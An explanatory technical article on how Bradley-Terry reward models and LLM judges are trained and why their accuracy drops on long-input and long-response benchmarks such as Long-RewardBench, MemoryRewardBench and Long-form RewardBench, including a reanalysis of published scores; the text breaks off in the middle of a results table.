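# Why reward models lose accuracy on long-context benchmarks outside their training data

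## What is a Bradley-Terry reward model, and what counts as long context?

A reward model scores or ranks responses to a prompt as a stand-in for human preference. People cannot grade every response that training produces, so developers of large language models (LLMs) collect a limited number of human judgements, fit a reward model to them, and then rely on its scores. Most of those judgements concern short exchanges, typically a question of a few sentences and an answer of a few hundred words. LLMs now also read long documents and research logs, and write reports of several thousand words. Reward models perform poorly on such material in several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026. It is harder to establish how much of this weakness comes from length itself, partly because "long context" covers two different tasks and partly because the benchmarks measure success in different ways.

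### From preference pairs to a score

A Bradley-Terry reward model is trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The labels can come from people or from other models. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used collection of about 80,000 pairs with both kinds of label. Human annotators labelled the HelpSteer2 part, GPT-4 labelled the OffsetBias part, and an older reward model, ArmoRM, labelled the Magpie part, which makes up nearly three quarters of the collection.

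A pair gives an order and no amounts. To get numbers out of it one needs an assumption about how scores produce preferences, and the usual one goes back to a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from a hidden positive strength for each item. The probability that one item wins is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is written as e^r, with r free to take any value, the model becomes

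P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B))

where x is the prompt, r(x,A) is the score of response A to that prompt, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the network so that the labelled preferences become as probable as possible. In practice it minimises, averaged over all pairs,

loss = −log σ(r(x,chosen) − r(x,rejected)).

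Suppose the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the model's probability for the labelled preference is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If the label were reversed, the same scores would give a probability of 0.18 and a loss of 1.70. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is the probability minus one, here −0.18, so a pair whose chosen response already scores much higher contributes little to further training.

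Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would have produced the same loss, because the loss depends only on the difference between them. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on score differences. It describes the result as a proxy fitted to comparisons, which the data don't fully determine outside the cases they cover. The label also doesn't record why a response was preferred, so if longer responses win more often in the training pairs, a score that rises with length will also lower the loss.

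Training on the difference between two responses' scores seems to help on short material. Liu and colleagues trained the same 27-billion-parameter model with eight losses and tested each version on RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models. The plain Bradley-Terry loss scored highest, at 93.8%, though five of the other seven were within about a point. A cross-entropy loss that raises or lowers each response's score independently reached 87.6%.

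Developers use the scores in several ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained (the "policy") writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. Best-of-N selection doesn't change the language model's weights. The model generates N responses, and the software keeps the one with the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also describes rejection sampling, a form of data filtering in which developers rank sampled responses and keep the best ones as training data.

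Best-of-N compares candidates for one prompt, so adding a constant to every score for that prompt doesn't change which candidate is chosen. But a filter that keeps everything above a fixed score compares responses across prompts, and the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't determine how scores for different prompts compare. Raw scores can mislead for other reasons too. When Liu and colleagues used ArmoRM scores to pick pairs from Magpie, responses by an 8-billion-parameter model often outscored those by 70-billion-parameter models. They suspected a bias in ArmoRM and manually subtracted 0.1 from the small model's scores.

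### A number or a written verdict

A language model normally outputs text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A classifier reward model, also called a "discriminative" model or a "sequence classifier", replaces the layer that predicts the next token with a small "head" that outputs a single number. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the head is a feedforward layer that converts the hidden state of the end-of-response token, the vector the network computes at that position, into the score. In a typical language model, each token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the state at the end of the sequence can reflect the whole prompt and response. That one vector must therefore contain all the information that affects the score, including anything relevant from a clause 80,000 tokens earlier.

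This design is still in use. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on training models for reasoning, describes a reward model built from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with a linear predictor on its last hidden layer and the Bradley-Terry objective.

A generative reward model, or LLM judge, keeps the ordinary output layer and writes its verdict as text, often after a critique of the responses. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the common pairwise form, which ends in a label for the better response. The critique lets the model work through a problem before giving a verdict, but it is less reliable evidence of how the model reached that verdict than it appears. Wang and colleagues compared model critiques with human ones and estimate that, even for state-of-the-art models, 20–30% of correct verdicts come with a flawed critique.

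Written verdicts can also fail in a way that classifier outputs cannot. Software has to extract the label or score from the text, which it can't do if the model rambles or answers in the wrong format. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested three judges fine-tuned for evaluation, using sets of four responses. One of them, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B, gave invalid output 69% of the time when asked to select the best response and 74% when asked to score each one. A benchmark counts invalid output as an error, so a judge can score well below the 50% expected from guessing on pairs. A score of 20% on pairs more likely means that the judge often returned no usable answer than that it prefers the worse response.

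In *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), the same judge picked the better of two responses in 49–60% of cases, depending on the task, but its accuracy was zero when the instruction was to rank two responses. Ranking two responses is logically the same as choosing between them, which suggests that the answer format caused the failure. A classifier always returns a number, so it can't fail this way, but its output also doesn't show when it has handled an input badly.

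### Long input is not long response

In the long-input case, a response must be checked against a prompt containing thousands of tokens of documents, code or dialogue. For example, judging two three-sentence answers to a question about the notice period in a 60,000-token contract means finding the right clause and checking each answer against it. Tang and colleagues built their benchmark, Long-RewardBench, around this case, with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. They find that existing reward models neglect context-response consistency, which is whether the input supports what the response says.

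Now consider a one-line request for a report on the history of a port, with two reports of 3,000 tokens each. There is no source to check against. The judge has to weigh organisation, coverage and consistency between sections, and perhaps notice a false date on the fourth page. This is the long-response case, where outputs run to roughly a thousand tokens or more. Huang and colleagues test it in Long-form RewardBench, and Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, test it in LongJudgeBench. (The names invite confusion: Long-RewardBench has long inputs, Long-form RewardBench long responses.)

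For a classifier, the two tasks also differ in where the paired token sequences diverge. It scores each response separately, as a sequence that starts with the prompt. In the contract example, the two sequences are identical for 60,000 tokens and differ only in the last hundred or so, while the two reports diverge almost from their first word. An LLM judge that selects among several candidates has to process all the responses at once. In the writing part of Long-form RewardBench, the chosen response averages 2,779 tokens and the rejected ones 2,090, so a judge that selects among four has about 9,000 tokens to process. Comparing the two architectures on long responses therefore also partly compares different input lengths.

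Results on one task therefore do not carry over to the other. A model might be good at spotting a badly organised report and bad at locating a clause. The evidence also differs by model type, since Tang and colleagues tested mostly generative judges, whereas most of the models in Huang and colleagues' table of top performers are classifiers. Some material fits both categories. One part of Long-form RewardBench includes answers based on retrieved documents, with chosen responses of about 1,000 tokens. A research agent's report may also be long and draw on an even longer log.

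### What an accuracy figure means

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model picks the response labelled better. Guessing gives 50%. Best-of-N accuracy is the share of prompts on which it puts the labelled best of N responses first, and there guessing gives 1/N. RewardBench 2, for instance, sets one correct response against three incorrect ones in five of its six domains, so chance is 25%. (The sixth, on questions with many right answers, has its own formula.)

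The same reward model will usually have lower accuracy on best-of-N tests than on pairwise ones. If a model scores the preferred response above any single rejected response 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will score it above all three rejected responses in 0.9³, or 73%, of cases. Real errors are correlated, so the drop is probably smaller, but accuracy can fall from 90% on pairs to 75% on sets of four without the model being any less skilled.

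Papers also use "best-of-N" to mean different things. Tang and colleagues use it for ranking all the responses in the correct order. Chance accuracy is then 50% for two responses, 16.7% for three and 4.2% for four, and they give 37.5% as the random baseline for their overall average. Huang and colleagues have the model pick the best of four responses on four of their five subsets and use pairs on the fifth, mathematical reasoning, so guessing would score around 30% overall. They also count a tie as an error. This rarely affects classifiers, whose scores almost never tie, but LLM judges often give two responses the same score. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 73.6% when it selected the best response and 40.8% when it scored each response separately.

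The choice of test set matters as much as the measure. A validation split is a part of the training collection that developers set aside before training. Its prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts, its responses come from the same models, and its lengths are similar, so high accuracy on it shows that the reward model has learned that collection rather than just memorised it. A held-out benchmark takes its prompts and responses from elsewhere. They may be harder or longer than the training data, have responses by different writers, or be labelled by a different standard of quality. The benchmark tests whether the reward model's score still tracks quality after such changes, which also occur in actual use.

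In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) chose among versions of their reward model by accuracy on human-verified pairs from their own pool, then tested the finished models on seven outside benchmarks. They also compared 31 existing open reward models and found that a rise from about 80% to over 90% on RewardBench did not reliably bring gains on the other benchmarks.

Keeping a benchmark's prompts out of training data takes work. In 2024 the maintainers of RewardBench alerted the Skywork team that some of its training prompts overlapped with the benchmark, and a check found 5,402 of them. Removing most of these prompts raised the models' RewardBench scores by about half a point, so the overlap had not obviously inflated the scores. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues took about 70% of the prompts from unreleased conversations with real users. Leading models score 20 or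 more points lower on it than on the original RewardBench, even though its responses are still short.

### How long the data are

| Data | Use | Length in tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | training | mean prompt 21, response 690 | Liu and colleagues (2024) |
| OffsetBias | training | mean prompt 69, response 222 | Liu and colleagues (2024) |
| WildGuardMix (selected pairs) | training | mean prompt 164, response 350 | Liu and colleagues (2024) |
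| Skywork Reward Preference 80K (includes the three above) | training | mean prompt 96, response 527 | Liu and colleagues (2024) |
| RewardBench | test | mean response 195 | Chen and colleagues |
| RewardBench 2 | test | mean response 312 | Chen and colleagues |
| JudgeBench | test | mean response 446 | Chen and colleagues |
| Long-form RewardBench | test | mean chosen response 3,208, rejected 2,741 | Huang and colleagues |
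| LongJudgeBench | test | mean response 9,250 | Chen and colleagues |
| Long-RewardBench | test | input up to 128,000 | Tang and colleagues |

The three papers that report mean lengths used different tokenizers, so small differences between their figures mean little, but the large differences are not in doubt. The gap between training and test data is far wider for inputs than for responses. A chosen response in Long-form RewardBench is on average six times as long as a response in the Skywork training set, while the longest inputs in Long-RewardBench are more than 1,300 times as long as the average Skywork prompt.

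An average doesn't show how long the longest training examples are, so the maximum sequence length in training also matters, and it varies considerably. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) gives a limit of 2,048 tokens for its reward models trained on the Skywork data, and the software truncates anything longer. An average pair in that data has around 620 tokens and fits easily, but the same limit would cut off more than a third of an average chosen response in Long-form RewardBench. The effect could be worse with a long input. If the software keeps only the first 2,048 tokens of a long contract, it removes both answers, leaving two identical sequences with identical scores. The Skywork-Reward-V2 classifiers, trained on 26 million pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss alone, had a limit of 16,000 tokens, which according to Liu and colleagues covers most of their samples.

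Such a limit sets the longest input the software would have accepted, but it doesn't measure how much long material the training data contained. The context window of the underlying language model is a poor guide for the same reason. Tang and colleagues note that two of the judges they went on to retrain, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B and Selene-Mini-Llama-3.1-8B, are built on models that natively support long contexts, but neither had been trained on long-context data.

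## How accurate are reward models when the input is long?

Long-RewardBench appeared in October 2025 as the first benchmark for reward models on long inputs. Its main result was that once the input passed 4,000 tokens, generative judges with up to 70 billion parameters chose the better of two responses less than half the time, which is worse than chance. The detailed results are more mixed. Some judges had context windows too short for the test, and others often failed to return a verdict. According to a table in the appendix, a Bradley-Terry classifier with 8 billion parameters chose correctly in 72% of the same pairs.

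### How Long-RewardBench makes worse responses

Tang and colleagues took their questions from existing long-context test sets, which supply a long context and a reference answer for each question. The questions cover seven tasks: answering questions about documents, summarising, learning a task from examples in the prompt, responding safely, citing sources, coding and doing mathematics. Several language models answered each question and an automatic metric scored the answers, with no human subjects involved. For summaries the metric was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference's wording reappears in the same order.

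To create clear differences in quality, the researchers damaged the input for some responses. For document questions, they removed the documents containing the evidence or made the context longer. For summaries, they cut off the end of the source. They also removed examples, inserted false citations and corrupted steps in mathematical solutions. In 500 of the 1,000 pairs, one model wrote both responses, and the damage included adding 4,000 to 8,000 tokens of distracting text or removing 4,000 to 32,000 tokens of context. In the other 500, two different models wrote the responses. The chosen response typically scores 40–80% higher on the metric than the rejected one.

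In the contract example from the previous section, a model that has read the right clause might answer that the notice period is 90 days, and the same model without that clause might answer 30. Both answers read well, so a judge has to check the contract to tell which is right. Pairs like this are a sensible way to test whether a judge checks a response against its source, but the metric used to label them can pick the wrong response. An accurate summary in fresh wording can score lower on ROUGE-L than a weaker one that shares phrases with the reference. Requiring a wide gap in scores makes such errors rarer but doesn't rule them out.

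Besides the pairs, the benchmark has 900 ranking items, 300 each with two, three and four responses, which brings the total to 1,900. One passage in the paper gives 2,200, but the counts by task and length add up to 1,900. In a set of four, the best response reaches more than 90% of the reference's score, the next 60–85%, the third 25–50%, and the last less than 15%.

The mix of tasks changes with length. Of the 140 safety items, 107 are in the 4K group and none are longer than 16K. There are 17 questions about a single document at 4K and 119 at 128K. A difference in accuracy between the shortest and longest inputs therefore partly reflects the difference between safety questions and document questions.

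### Does accuracy fall below 50% at 4,000 tokens?

In a preliminary study by Tang and colleagues, all four judges tested scored below 50% at 4,000 tokens, and none recovered consistently at greater lengths. Two were general-purpose models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and two were fine-tuned for evaluation, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B and Selene-1-Mini-Llama-3.1-8B. The test used questions about a single document and synthetic reasoning problems, with 150 pairs in each of seven length ranges. Below 1,000 tokens most of the judges did well, and Skywork-Critic was right almost 100% of the time on the document questions. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% on the reasoning problems at 128,000 tokens.

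The same paper also reports pairwise accuracy by length for a larger group of judges. The table below shows results for eight of them, along with their scores on the original RewardBench, which has short inputs, for comparison. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | RewardBench | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 84.1 | 61.4 | 57.1 | 59.6 | 64.2 | 69.8 | 80.8 |
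| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 57.9 | 49.0 | 57.5 | 56.5 | 64.7 | 80.9 |
| Selene-Mini-Llama-3.1-8B | 82.1 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 51.0 | 56.0 | 59.0 | 57.0 |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 59.5 | 58.1 | 60.5 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 85.4 | 74.9 | 59.7 | 44.5 | 32.8 | 45.7 | 36.5 |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 84.4 | 65.4 | 55.0 | 27.4 | 16.8 | 19.0 | 0.8 |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-70B | 78.5 | 61.4 | 42.4 | 30.1 | 20.4 | 15.5 | 9.6 |
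| Gemma-2-27B-IT | 80.9 | 44.0 | 13.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 4,000 tokens, nine of the twelve judges that did not receive the paper's long-context training score above 50%. Llama-3.3-70B, which scored below 50% at this length in the preliminary study, reaches 74.9%. So the general claim that accuracy collapses at 4,000 tokens doesn't hold even in the paper's own results.

After that, the trend differs between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B are by far the most accurate on the longest inputs. Accuracy stays roughly flat up to 64K for the two small judges built on Llama 3.1 and falls steeply for the other four models in the table.

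Length alone can't explain Gemini's results. Its accuracy falls from 88.1% on RewardBench to 57.9% at 4K tokens, then rises 23 points as the inputs become 32 times longer. The task mix probably accounts for some of this pattern, since Gemini is right on only 37.9% of the safety pairs and most of those pairs are in the 4K group. Labels taken from automatic metrics may account for more of it.

### Scores far below chance

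As the previous section noted, a pairwise score far below 50% usually means that a judge often gave no usable answer. Con-J-Qwen2-7B's 0.8% at 128K is an extreme case. If the scoring counts unusable output as wrong, a judge's reported accuracy is the share of pairs on which it gives a usable verdict, multiplied by its accuracy on those pairs. If the judge does no worse than guessing when it answers, it is right on at least half of those pairs, so the share can be at most twice the reported accuracy. Hermes-3, with 9.6% at 128K, would then have returned a usable verdict on at most 19% of the pairs, and Llama-3.3-70B, with 36.5%, on at most 73%.

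Tang and colleagues offer a similar diagnosis. They attribute the below-chance averages to severe problems with the format of the answers. In the outputs they inspected, judges ignored the required format, gave verdicts unconnected to the context, or wrote an explanation that contradicted the verdict. In that last case the judge may have worked out which response was better and then named the other one. The researchers conclude that the judges have some underlying ability to evaluate long inputs. (They also report that the models' attention misses the relevant passages, which would be a more basic fault.)

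Gemma-2-27B scores zero from 16K onwards, and so does Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B, another judge in the full results. Gemma 2 and the original Llama 3 both have context windows of about 8,000 tokens, so neither judge could process a whole prompt from the longer groups. Their averages over all lengths, 9.6% and 9.2%, are therefore very poor measures of how well they judge.

Con-J is a less clear case. Its 32,000-token window explains its failure at 128K, but its accuracy had already dropped to 27.4% at 16K, well inside the window. By the same reasoning as before, it returned a usable verdict on at most 55% of pairs at 16K. The short training examples described in the previous section are a plausible cause. Like Hermes-3, Con-J had a real problem with long inputs, but it mainly showed up as a failure to give an answer.

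A missing verdict is still a failure for a developer, but it is much easier to handle than a wrong one. Software can detect a missing verdict and retry or discard the item, whereas a confident wrong verdict goes into training undetected.

### What the classifiers scored

An appendix to the Long-RewardBench paper reports the accuracy on each task of two classifiers, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and GRM-Llama3-8B, along with an overall average that combines pairs and rankings. It doesn't report an overall accuracy for pairs alone, but this can be calculated from the task results by weighting each task by its number of pairs.

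| Task | Pairs | Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | GRM-Llama3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document questions | 240 | 64.6% | 55.4% | 65.4% |
| Summaries | 200 | 80.5% | 47.5% | 57.5% |
| Learning from examples | 160 | 80.6% | 50.6% | 84.4% |
| Safety | 140 | 59.3% | 64.3% | 37.9% |
| Citation | 100 | 69.0% | 60.0% | 49.5% |
| Code | 100 | 72.0% | 62.0% | 37.1% |
| Mathematics | 60 | 83.3% | 68.3% | 80.0% |
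| **All pairs** | **1,000** | **71.9%** | **56.2%** | **59.5%** |

The Skywork model's percentages correspond to 155, 161, 129, 83, 69, 72 and 50 correct pairs, or 719 out of 1,000. As a check, combining this result with the model's ranking scores gives an overall average of 50.1%, which matches the paper. GRM's average also matches, at 47.6%. Gemini's comes to 41.1%, but the paper gives 40.9%, so its total may be slightly off.

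The same calculation puts Qwen2.5-72B at 63.9%, Selene-Mini at 56.7%, Skywork-Critic-8B at about 56% and Llama-3.3-70B at 54.0%. The remaining generative judges are below 50%. These numbers require a correction because several rows of the main results, including Qwen2.5-72B's, seem to list the tasks in alphabetical order under headings that are in a different order. Qwen's entry under "Safety" is 73.8%, which no whole number of correct answers out of 140 can produce. It matches 118 correct answers out of 160, and the task on learning from examples has 160 pairs. Reordering the row also reproduces the printed average.

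With 1,000 pairs, the margin of error is about three points either way. The Skywork classifier's lead over every generative judge without long-context training is much larger than that, but GRM and Gemini are too close to tell which is more accurate. GRM is only modestly better than guessing.

The most accurate model on the test pairs is a Bradley-Terry classifier. It beats general-purpose models nine times its size, even though many of the test inputs were longer than its training limit of 16,000 tokens. This counts against the view that a scalar score trained on preference pairs is unsuited to long inputs. GRM is also an 8-billion-parameter classifier built on a Llama model, but it is 16 points less accurate, and the gap can't be explained by the single-number output because both models share it.

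Part of the classifiers' advantage is that they always give an answer. Llama-3.3-70B scored 54%, which is what it would score if it failed to answer a quarter of the pairs and was right on 72% of the rest. The paper doesn't report how often each judge returned unusable output, so these figures can't establish whether classifiers judge long inputs better or only fail less often.

The appendix also doesn't break down the classifiers' accuracy by length, so we can't tell from the average whether accuracy drops sharply on long inputs. About 43% of the benchmark's items are in the 32K, 64K and 128K groups. If the pairs have the same distribution, a classifier that was right 88% of the time up to 16K and guessed on everything longer would score about 72%, the same as one that was right 72% of the time at every length. GRM's result is similarly ambiguous. The Llama 3 model in its name has a window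 of about 8,000 tokens, so GRM may have been guessing on more than half of the items because it never received the whole input.

### The ranking scores

The rankings are harder to interpret, because the chance levels in the paper don't match its metric. Tang and colleagues define the score for a set of N responses as the share that the judge puts in the correct position:

score = (number of responses in the correct position) / N.

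If the correct order is A, B, C and the judge answers A, C, B, the score is one third because only A is in the right place. A random order of N responses puts one in the right place on average, so the chance score is 1/N, or 50% for two responses, 33.3% for three and 25% for four. The chance levels printed in the paper, 50%, 16.7% and 4.2%, are for getting the entire order right.

The rounding of the scores shows that they count correct positions rather than fully correct orders. There are 300 sets of three responses, so a score based on fully correct orders could only change in steps of a third of a point. GRM scores 33.6% on these sets, but 100 correct orders would give 33.3% and 101 would give 33.7%. Getting 302 of the 900 positions right does give 33.6%. Skywork-Critic-8B scores 0.1% on the same sets, while even one fully correct order would give 0.3%. Because the scores count positions,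 the printed chance levels for three and four responses are too low.

The correction changes the overall baseline. With the right chance levels, random guessing would average

(1,000 × 50 + 300 × 50 + 300 × 33.3 + 300 × 25) / 1,900 = 43.4%,

compared with the 37.5% in the paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 40.9%, and Qwen2.5-72B, at 42.7%, are above the printed baseline and below the corrected one. Missing or malformed rankings could explain that, as they could for the pairs.

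They can't explain the classifiers' results. GRM scores 55.7%, 33.6% and 24.7% on sets of two, three and four responses, so it is at chance once there are more than two. Against the printed baselines, it would have looked twice as good as guessing on sets of three and six times as good on sets of four. Skywork-Reward-V2 scores 41.0%, 20.3% and 16.2%, all below chance. A classifier compares two responses' scores both to rank them and to choose between them, yet Skywork-Reward-V2 is right on 72% of the pairs and 41% of the two-response rankings. With 300 sets, that gap is far too large to be luck.

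The two halves of the benchmark must differ in something other than input length. The ranking items are more often open-ended questions and summaries, where overlap with a reference is a weaker sign of quality. That may explain the gap, but the Skywork model did well on summary pairs. The labels or the scoring could also be faulty. Until someone explains the gap, the results on pairs are the better evidence.

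### Newer judges on MemoryRewardBench

In January 2026 the same group published a second benchmark, *MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026), with larger length groups and more recent models. They tested 13 language models as judges on 2,400 pairs, with contexts of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Every model had a context window of at least 128,000 tokens, which removes one of the main problems with the earlier results.

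The benchmark covers language models that read long material in chunks and keep a running set of notes, their "memory", from which they produce the final answer. The judge receives the original context and two records of this process with their results, and has to choose the better record. In some pairs only one record leads to the right answer. In others both do, and the judge has to notice that one set of notes is cluttered or incomplete. The pairs are divided equally between reasoning over long contexts, following long conversations and writing long texts.

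Overall accuracy ranges from 38.2% for Qwen2.5-7B to 74.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro reaches 71.6%, and the best open model, GLM-4.5-Air, reaches 68.2%. Tang and colleagues count an answer as wrong if their software can't parse it, so the lowest scores again probably include many missing verdicts. They tested no classifiers, arguing that only generative models can evaluate this kind of memory. A classifier can't write the explanation that the benchmark asks for, but it could score each record, and the accuracy figures depend only on which record the judge prefers.

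Accuracy depends heavily on the type of flaw. Claude Opus 4.5 was right in 91–93% of the reasoning pairs when the rejected record came from an input with the key evidence removed, but in only 48–53% when the flaw was redundant or irrelevant material in the notes. Length can't explain the gap, because the easier pairs are not shorter. Among the redundancy pairs with purely sequential notes, 40% are in the 8K group, the shortest in the benchmark.

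The redundancy labels may also be unclear. According to the appendix, the chosen record in some of these pairs keeps the model's faulty updates along with the corrections, while the rejected record leaves the faulty updates out. A careful human might well prefer the rejected record because it is shorter.

The later sections of the paper break the results down by length:

| Judge | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
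|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.9% | 79.7% | 78.3% | 73.4% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 69.0% | 75.4% | 75.3% | 63.3% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 67.8% | 63.6% | 76.7% | 66.8% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0% | 58.4% | 59.7% | 55.1% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55.1% | 58.1% | 53.2% | 46.2% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.4% | 58.1% | 58.0% | 44.6% | 35.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1% | 48.1% | 49.8% | 44.2% | 26.4% |
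| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9% | 28.8% | 44.2% | 42.8% | 45.6% |

Tang and colleagues write that accuracy invariably declines with length. Their figures support a weaker statement. Most judges do worse at 128K than at 8K, but several do best at 16K or 32K, and Qwen2.5-7B improves by almost 17 points. The size of the decline depends heavily on the model. The eight newest models in the breakdown, which are the three proprietary ones, GLM-4.5-Air and four from the open Qwen3 series, lose between 2 and 8 points from 8K to 128K. Llama-3.1-8B loses 19 and Llama-3.3-70B about 30. (The paper gives two different overall averages for Llama-3.3-70B, 57.6% and 52.9%, so its exact figures are uncertain.)

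As in Long-RewardBench, the mix of tasks varies between length groups. Even the best judges do little better than chance on sequential redundancy pairs, which make up 24% of the 8K group and 9% of the 128K group. This makes the shortest group harder than it would be with an even mix, so the effect of length is probably somewhat larger than it appears in the table.

The order in which a judge sees the two records can matter as much as length. In one test, Llama-3.3-70B averaged 62.1% when the better record came first and 33.6% when it came second, a gap about as large as its decline from 8K to 128K. GLM-4.5-Air's accuracy dropped by about 10 points when the better record came second, while Qwen3-4B did slightly better. The main results use a random order, so this bias doesn't favour either record overall, but it shows that some verdicts depended little on the content. Classifiers don't have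 this problem because they score each candidate separately.

### A rerun with 2026 models

In November 2026, Subramanian reran part of Long-RewardBench for *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026). He sampled up to 60 pairs at each length from 4K to 64K and had 243 left after removing duplicates. The paper is mainly about "decision models", which read a text and a question with fixed options and return a probability for each option without writing any text. Like classifier reward models, they read the input in a single pass, but they see both responses together.

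The smallest of them, Kev-4B, has 4 billion parameters, and its training data contained no human preferences. Its accuracy is therefore evidence of how well a small model can judge long inputs without writing out any reasoning, but not of how well Bradley-Terry training works.

The next table shows results for six of the models. The length columns cover the 216 pairs that fit within Kev-4B's limit of 65,536 tokens, and the last column covers all 243. Rejected and unanswered items count as wrong.

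| Judge | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | All 243 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 59 | 59 | 48 | 41 | 9 | 243 |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 84.7% | 84.7% | 77.1% | 80.5% | 77.8% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 83.1% | 84.7% | 72.9% | 80.5% | 88.9% | 81.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72.9% | 76.3% | 75.0% | 58.5% | 55.6% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 79.7% | 71.2% | 64.6% | 73.2% | 66.7% | 71.8% |
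| Jev 1.14 (decision model) | 78.0% | 66.1% | 66.7% | 61.0% | 77.8% | 70.8% |
| Kev-4B (decision model) | 78.0% | 59.3% | 56.2% | 56.1% | 44.4% | 55.6% |

GPT-5.6 shows no clear decline in accuracy with length and no evidence of a threshold at 4,000 tokens. It agrees with the benchmark's label on more than four pairs in five, which limits how much of the original inaccuracy bad labels can explain. At 4K, even Kev-4B scores 78%, far above the 57.9% that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored at that length a year earlier. The samples differ, so the two scores aren't directly comparable, and newer models are generally stronger. Still, it seems unlikely that a model with 4 billion parameters reads 4,000 tokens so much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, so the way the two studies asked for a verdict probably also matters. Subramanian asked the generative judges for only a choice and a probability, and fewer than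 1% of their calls across his benchmarks failed or gave invalid output.

Long inputs seem to make the decision models less accurate. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of short questions with checkable answers, Jev 1.14 scores 82.3% and GPT-5.6 without reasoning scores 84.4%, which isn't a statistically significant difference. On the long pairs, Jev is about 10 points behind GPT-5.6, which is significant. Reading in a single pass doesn't fully explain the drop, since Opus 5.5 scores 94.7% on JudgeBench with reasoning but is level with Jev on the long pairs.

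Kev-4B has the sharpest early drop of the models in the table. At 4K it is statistically indistinguishable from all the generative judges, but at 8K its accuracy is 19 points lower than at 4K, falling from 46 correct out of 59 pairs to 35 out of 59. A rough 95% interval for the difference is 2 to 35 points, so the drop is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. At 64K the model was right on four of nine pairs, a sample too small to distinguish its accuracy from guessing or from its average at shorter lengths.

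Its overall score of 55.6% includes 27 pairs that it rejected as too long, which count as wrong. Its accuracy on the rest was 62.5%. The effect is larger for Microsoft Decision-1, a decision model with a 32,000-token window, which failed to answer 86 of the 243 pairs. It scores 45.5% on the full set, apparently worse than guessing, but 70.4% on the pairs it answered.

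## How accurate are reward models when the response is long and open-ended?

Scores on the two main benchmarks for long responses differ widely. On Long-form RewardBench (Huang et al., March 2026), the top overall score is 74.9%, achieved by a Bradley-Terry classifier with only 3 billion parameters. On LongJudgeBench (Chen et al., June 2026), eight configurations of LLM judges averaged 53% when they had no rubric or reference answer. Responses in LongJudgeBench are about three times as long, but the benchmarks also differ in who made the labels, what the judge has to do and how ties count, and those differences probably matter more.

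### How LLMs labelled Long-form RewardBench

Huang and colleagues took their prompts from existing collections of Quora questions, questions with retrieved documents, real chatbot conversations, writing requests and mathematics problems. More than 15 LLMs answered them. For all the subsets except mathematics, which the benchmark calls "Reasoning", other LLMs judged the answers. GPT-4o wrote a list of weighted criteria for each prompt and scored the answers against it. The researchers picked one answer at random as the chosen response and added three with lower scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the chosen response with each of the three, and the set stayed in the benchmark only if the chosen response clearly won every time. In each mathematics pair, only one response reaches the correct final answer.

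This procedure removes close comparisons, so the sets should be easier than four answers picked at random. Most of the chosen responses also come from large proprietary models, and most of the rejected ones come from smaller models. A reward model could do fairly well by detecting a stronger model's writing, without processing the argument of a 3,000-token answer.

The benchmark's stated total is 1,816, but the subset counts in the same table add up to about 1,580 sets. Weighting by those counts reproduces nearly all the overall scores, so the larger number is probably a mistake. (It can't be a count of individual responses, since there are more than 5,000 of those.)

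The table below shows nine of the 22 models in the main results. All figures are percentages except the lengths in the first row.

| Model | Type | Questions | Retrieval | Chat | Writing | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length of chosen response (tokens) | | 1,463 | 995 | 2,286 | 2,779 | 6,182 | 3,208 |
| Guessing | | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 | about 32 |
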